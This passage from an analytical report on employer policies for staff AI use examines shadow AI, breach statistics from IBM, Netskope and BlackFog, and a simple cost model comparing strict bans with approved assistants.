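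This would be familiar to people who study *shadow IT*, the older term for technology that staff use without their IT department's approval. In the research that Canale and Soulis summarise, which spans more than a decade, the usual cause is that a team needs a tool sooner than central IT can supply it, and consumer software makes it easy to go ahead without asking. They also cite a mathematical model of staff bringing their own AI to work, in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as baseline measures do. That result depends on the numbers assumed in the model, so it can't establish how real staff behave.

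An employer can learn what staff need from the unapproved tools they use. Canale and Soulis describe a study of 27 shadow systems in which organisations that discovered such a system phased it out, replaced it or kept it under proper management. Some of the Australian operators already monitor which public AI assistants their staff open and use the results to decide what to approve next.

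## Does tiering reduce harm?

Tiering probably reduces harm when the data is very sensitive, but the main figures on AI and data breaches don't prove it. Most measure exposures rather than damage, and the few that measure damage don't compare similar organisations with and without tiers. For routine work, the time lost to a strict rule may outweigh the harm it prevents, even if all staff obey it.

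### What IBM counted

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) announced the company's latest annual study of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM paid for the study and analysed the results, and it sells the kinds of product that the results favour.

About 21 percent of the organisations reported an attack on one of their AI models or applications. Of those, 92 percent lacked proper access controls on their AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) describes proper access controls as role-based access and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

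The study also has a figure for shadow AI, which rose from 20 to 43 percent in a year, but press reports disagree about what it is a percentage of. ComplexDiscovery gives it as a share of the 602 organisations, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) as a share of security incidents, and Callahan (2026), in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, as a share of all security breaches.

The previous year's edition helps to settle this. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) prints the question, which asked whether the organisation had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. Twenty percent answered yes, 69 percent no, and 11 percent were unsure. If Ponemon asked the same question in 2026, ComplexDiscovery is right, and about 259 of the 602 organisations had at least one such incident. (IBM may have caused some of the confusion, because its 2025 report also calls the 20 percent a share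 of breaches.)

An organisation with 50 security incidents counts in full towards the 43 percent even if only one of them involved shadow AI. Getting rid of shadow AI may therefore prevent a much smaller share of breaches than it might if shadow AI had figured in 43 percent of all breaches.

Summaries of the study also give different denominators for other figures. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says that 68 percent of organisations with an AI-related incident lacked AI governance policies. ComplexDiscovery gives 68 percent for all breached organisations, and says about half of that 68 percent had a policy in development.

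The rise in shadow AI incidents is probably real. Even if every organisation that was unsure in 2025 had experienced one, the earlier figure would have been only 31 percent. But each edition studies different organisations, and AI use grew so fast between editions that incidents could have doubled even if people were just as careful as before.

The 92 and 43 percent figures also describe different events. An employee who pastes a customer list into a public assistant may contribute to the 43 percent. The 92 percent covers attacks on AI that the organisation itself uses, often through a compromised plug-in or a badly configured cloud service. It is therefore relevant to only one part of tiering, limiting who can access an approved system.

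### Why 92 percent proves little by itself

The 92 percent figure does not show that access controls prevent attacks on AI, because it covers only organisations that had an incident. Judging the controls also requires knowing how common they were among organisations that had no such incident.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have an AI-related incident and, as in IBM's study, 92 of those 100 lack access controls. The table shows the results if 90 percent of all firms lack them, and if 60 percent do.

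| | 90% of all firms lack controls | 60% of all firms lack controls |
|---|---|---|
| Firms without controls | 900 | 600 |
| Incidents among them | 92 (10.2%) | 92 (15.3%) |
| Firms with controls | 100 | 400 |
| Incidents among them | 8 (8.0%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Risk without controls, compared with risk with them | 1.3 times | 7.7 times |

In general, if a share $c$ of the firms with incidents lack controls, and a share $b$ of all firms do, the ratio of the two risks is

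$$\frac{c/b}{(1-c)/(1-b)}.$$

If 92 percent of all firms lacked controls, the ratio would be exactly 1, and we could conclude from the widely cited figure only that controls are rare.

IBM has published a figure that could fill the gap. Its *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40 percent of the organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. The other 60 percent did not, which gives the higher ratio of 7.7. It also means that about 51 percent of the organisations with no AI-related incident lacked controls, compared with 92 percent of those with one.

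This seemingly good evidence for access controls rests on very few organisations. Twenty-one percent of 602 is about 126, and only about 10 of those had proper controls. If five more of the 126 had judged their controls proper, the ratio would fall from 7.7 to about 4.9.

The two figures may come from differently worded questions, one about using access controls and the other about lacking *proper* ones. An organisation that has just had an attacker in its AI system is unlikely to call its controls proper, whereas one that has had no trouble may be content with the same controls. This would make controls look more effective than they are.

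Neither ratio shows that access controls prevent incidents. Organisations with controls probably also have larger security teams and install updates sooner, so they might have had fewer incidents anyway. Other biases make controls look less effective than they are. An organisation that uses no AI has no controls on it and can't have an attack on it. Controls also tend to come with logs, which make an organisation more likely to notice an attack.

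Another problem is that every organisation in the sample had a breach of some kind, so the study omits any whose access controls prevented breaches entirely. ComplexDiscovery adds that Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement, not at random, and that the selection favoured those with mature security programmes. The ratio of 7.7 therefore describes these 602 organisations and may be quite different elsewhere.

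### The damage that IBM did record

According to ComplexDiscovery, IBM's study found that 49 percent of shadow AI incidents led to data being lost or compromised, 42 percent disrupted operations and 35 percent damaged the organisation's reputation. The organisation paid a regulatory fine in about one in five incidents.

Lost data is only an exposure until someone misuses it, but disruption and fines are real damage. It is less clear that shadow AI makes them more likely. In the 2025 edition, 32 percent of all breaches led to a fine, compared with one in five shadow AI incidents in 2026. The years and perhaps the questions differ, so this doesn't show that shadow AI is safer than other causes of a breach, but the 2026 figure alone doesn't show that it is unusually dangerous either.

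The cost figures are clearer evidence against shadow AI. Breaches that involved it cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. If they made up 43 percent of the breaches in the study, the others averaged about $4.69 million, so breaches involving shadow AI cost about 15 percent more. Organisation size could explain some of the difference, because large organisations have more staff who might use an unapproved tool and tend to have more records to lose.

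Two of the study's cost factors come close to measuring access by role, though they cover all of an organisation's systems and not just AI. Good identity and access management was associated with breach costs $225,622 below the average. *The AI Tipping Point Is an Identity Tipping Point*, a post by the identity software vendor Radiant Logic, reports that excessive privileges and poor role management were associated with costs $177,313 above the average. Each amount is less than 5 percent of the average breach cost. The study looks at each factor in isolation, so the $225,622 difference may partly reflect other things that well-run organisations do.

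IBM's figures also cover only costs to the organisation, namely detection, notification, the response afterwards and lost business. A customer whose identity is stolen may spend months sorting it out, but the total includes that harm only if the organisation ends up paying for it. The study estimates the costs from interviews, not financial records. It can give a rough idea of what breaches cost firms, but a hospital or a child protection agency would want to know how breaches affect patients and children.

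### Fewer violations per prompt

Netskope's traffic data seems more encouraging. Between October 2024 and October 2025, detected violations of data rules in the average organisation doubled to 223 a month, while prompts rose sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month. The rate of detected violations therefore fell by two thirds, from about 37 per 1,000 prompts to about 12.

Part of the fall comes from heavier use, as the average user sent about twice as many prompts as before. The number of users tripled but the number who broke a rule only doubled, so the share who broke one fell by a third, to 3 percent. Those who did break rules broke them about as often as before, even though prompts per user had generally risen.

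Tiering may explain part of the drop in the rate, since many people moved to accounts managed by their employers during that year. But people who first used an assistant for contracts and code may also have started asking it for restaurant names and birthday messages, which would lower the rate without protecting any sensitive data.

The fall could also be due to worse detection. If 5 percent of prompts contain something sensitive at both the start and the end of the year, but the share of these that the software detects drops from 75 to 25 percent, then detected sensitive prompts would fall from 3.75 to 1.25 percent of all prompts.

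| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a month | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| Sensitive prompts | 150 | 900 |
| Share detected | 75% | 25% |
| Detected violations | About 112 | 225 |
| Undetected | About 38 | 675 |

The detected violations match Netskope's figures almost exactly, yet staff are no more careful than before and undetected exposures have risen eighteenfold. The detection rates are invented, but some drop in detection is plausible, for example if use grew fastest in the half of organisations that had no enforceable data rules for AI apps.

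The number of violations also depends on what an employer forbids. If a firm approves an assistant for customer contracts, uploading a contract to it is no longer a violation, so the count falls on the day the policy changes even though the same contracts go to the same provider. The new agreement with the provider may well make those uploads safer, but the count would fall just as much if it didn't.

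Comparisons between organisations are also hard to interpret. In the top quarter of organisations, Netskope detected an average of 2,100 violations a month, by 13 percent of AI users. Those organisations may have careless staff, strict rules or very good detectors. More recently, *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reported a 93 percent rise in employees attempting to upload sensitive data to AI tools, but if AI use more than doubled in the same period, the average user became less likely to try.

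### When the leak is in the approved tool

A survey published in November 2026 suggests that approving a tool doesn't stop data exposures. McCague (2026) announced the results for BlackFog in *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools*. The survey covered 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees.

Forty-seven percent of survey respondents (188 people) said their organisation had exposed sensitive data through an AI tool. Mitchell (2026) reports in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* that 77 percent of the organisations with an incident said a company-approved tool was involved. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, gives the same 77 percent as a share of incidents. Mitchell's version is probably correct, because a survey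 like this normally asks each person about their organisation rather than collecting a list of incidents.

BlackFog's chief executive concluded that security teams need to control what staff enter as well as which tools they use. BlackFog sells software for this, but he is probably right, since the Copilot fault and the overshared files both caused problems in approved tools. However, the 77 percent figure has the same weakness as IBM's 92 percent. Much of the use happens in approved tools, so many of the incidents would too, even if those tools were quite safe.

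If staff did half of their sensitive AI work in approved tools, and those tools accounted for 77 percent of the incidents, each task in an approved tool would be about 3.3 times as likely to cause an incident as a task in an unapproved one. If they did 90 percent of it there, each task would be only a little over a third as likely to do so. The two kinds of tool would be equally risky if approved tools carried exactly 77 percent of the work. (This assumes that the other 23 percent involved only unapproved tools. Some organisations presumably had both kinds of incident, which blurs the comparison.)

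Firms also see more of what happens in the tools they manage. Only 48 percent of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, and 54 percent could block unapproved tools. The survey therefore probably misses more exposures in unapproved tools than in approved ones.

Some of these respondents may also have counted free versions of approved tools as approved. In its January survey of 2,000 employees, BlackFog found that 34 percent used free versions of tools that their company had approved. If a firm has bought ChatGPT Enterprise and an employee pastes a contract into a free ChatGPT account, a security chief might reasonably say that the employee used an approved tool, even though the contract went to a public assistant.

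In the survey, 56 percent of respondents backed their AI policies with comprehensive technical controls, while 35 percent had a written rule about prompts and nothing to enforce it. Comparing exposures in the two groups could have been more useful, but neither Mitchell nor Coker reports how many each group had. Even that comparison would need care, because a firm that has just had a bad leak is more likely to buy controls.

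### Why harm is hard to measure

Researchers count exposures partly because harm is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 sensitive prompts leads to serious harm, and tiering halves that rate. A study would need about 470,000 sensitive prompts with tiering and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

If a typical organisation sends 18,000 prompts a month and 1 percent of them are sensitive, the study would need about 220 such organisations under each rule for a year. Researchers would then expect to find 47 cases of harm in one group and about 24 in the other, but only if they could trace every fraud and injury back to a prompt.

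A large government could give an approved assistant to randomly chosen offices a year before the rest, then compare complaints, fraud losses and errors in letters between the two groups. Counting all such damage, whatever its cause, would avoid tracing each case to a prompt. But it would require a larger study, because most fraud and most bad letters have nothing to do with AI.

### Strict and open rules compared

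Without such a study, an employer has to estimate. A simple model helps to show which estimates matter most.

Consider the sensitive tasks that staff would like to do with an AI assistant. Under a *strict* rule, no assistant may receive the data. Staff do a share $s$ of the tasks in unapproved tools anyway, and the rest without AI. Under an *open* rule, the employer provides an approved assistant for the data. Staff do a share $p$ of the tasks in the approved assistant and a share $q$ in unapproved tools, and the rest without AI. Let $u$ be the expected harm from a task in an unapproved tool and $a$ the expected harm from a task in the approved one. The strict rule is safer only if

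$$s \cdot u < p \cdot a + q \cdot u.$$

Take some illustrative numbers. Under the open rule, staff do 80 percent of the tasks in the approved assistant and 5 percent in unapproved tools, so $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.05$. If a task in the approved assistant carries a tenth of the risk, $a/u = 0.1$ and the strict rule is safer only while

$$s < 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.13.$$

The ban causes more harm than it prevents once staff secretly do more than 13 percent of the sensitive tasks in unapproved tools. If the approved assistant is half as risky as the unapproved tools, so that $a/u = 0.5$, this limit rises to 45 percent. A ban is therefore much easier to justify when the approved assistant is less safe.

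The condition is easier to think about in another form:

$$s - q < p \cdot \frac{a}{u}.$$

The left side is displacement, the extra use of unapproved tools that the ban causes. The right side is the risk from all the new use that the approved assistant leads to. With $a/u = 0.1$, the right side is 0.08, so a ban fails if it pushes more than 8 in 100 sensitive tasks into unapproved tools.

In Denmark, about 16 percent of workers under a ban had used a chatbot anyway. That is above the limit of 13 percent and well below 45, but it is a share of workers rather than tasks. Someone who used a chatbot once in secret didn't do all their sensitive work in it, so the share of tasks was probably a good deal lower. On that evidence, a ban could be safer than even a fairly good approved assistant, if safety were all that mattered.

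BlackFog's 77 percent gives a very rough estimate of $a/u$. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.05$, approved tools carry 94 percent of the AI work. If they also account for 77 percent of the incidents, a task in an approved tool is about a fifth as likely to cause an incident as one in an unapproved tool, which puts the limit for $s$ at about 0.22. This estimate relies on invented shares and treats every exposure as equally harmful. If the provider of the approved tool must delete the data within 30 days, an exposure there is probably less serious than one in a personal account.

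### Adding the lost work

The comparison so far gives the open rule no credit for the work that staff get done with the assistant. Under the strict rule, they do more tasks by hand. If each task done with AI brings a benefit $b$, after allowing for the assistant's mistakes, the strict rule is better overall only if

$$s \cdot u + (p + q - s) \cdot b < p \cdot a + q \cdot u.$$

The new term is the benefit lost on tasks that staff would have done with AI under the open rule but don't under the strict one. (It assumes that an unapproved tool is as useful as the approved one.)

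Counting the lost benefit can reverse the result. Suppose $a/u = 0.1$ and everyone obeys the ban, so $s = 0$. The ban then avoids an expected harm of $0.13u$ per task but gives up a benefit of $0.85b$. If $b$ is more than about 15 percent of $u$, the ban is a mistake even with perfect obedience.

The ratio of $b$ to $u$ depends mostly on the data. An assistant might save 15 minutes on a memo about parking spaces and the same on one about a secret takeover, but a leak of the takeover memo could cost millions. The table uses invented amounts for three kinds of data. The benefit is $10 per task in every row, and $p$ and $q$ are as before. The last two columns give the total cost per 100 tasks, including lost work under the strict rule.

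| Data | $u$ | $a$ | $s$ | Strict rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine drafts | $1 | $0.10 | 0.30 | $580 | $13 |
| Customer records | $50 | $5 | 0.15 | $1,450 | $650 |
| Takeover plans | $5,000 | $2,500 | 0.02 | $10,830 | $225,000 |

For routine drafts, leaks cost almost nothing under the strict rule, but it wastes $550 of work. For customer records, the harm is nearly the same under both rules, $750 and $650, so the choice depends on the lost work. For takeover plans, the lost work is trivial and the ban is about 20 times cheaper.

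The other inputs also change with the data. Staff are more likely to ignore a ban on pasting in a harmless memo than a ban on pasting in a takeover plan, so the table uses a lower $s$ for the plans. The approved assistant's advantage may also shrink as the data becomes more valuable. A contract that forbids training on customers' data removes a good part of the risk for an ordinary memo, but it does much less to protect against a spy who is willing to spend a year breaking into the provider.

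Expected cost is a poor measure of the risk to a firm's most valuable secrets. If staff put 10,000 of them into one approved assistant, a single fault could expose them all at once. Expected cost does not distinguish this from 10,000 separate small leaks spread over many years, but a firm could survive those and go bankrupt after the large one.

There are alternatives to a ban for such data. If staff did 2 percent of the tasks in unapproved tools under either rule, displacement would be zero, and the choice would depend on whether $a$ is smaller than $b$. An approved assistant for takeover plans would be worth having if its expected harm were below $10 per task, one five-hundredth of the harm from an unapproved tool. An ordinary business contract is unlikely to reduce harm that far. The Pentagon is trying to do so by running copies of commercial models on its secret network.

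Hospitals can't use these figures as they stand, because their $b$ also includes the effects on patients of getting letters sooner and of wrong doses. $b$ could be far more than $10 per task, but it is negative if doctors miss enough of the assistant's errors. The open rule would then do more harm than the ban even if no patient's data leaked.
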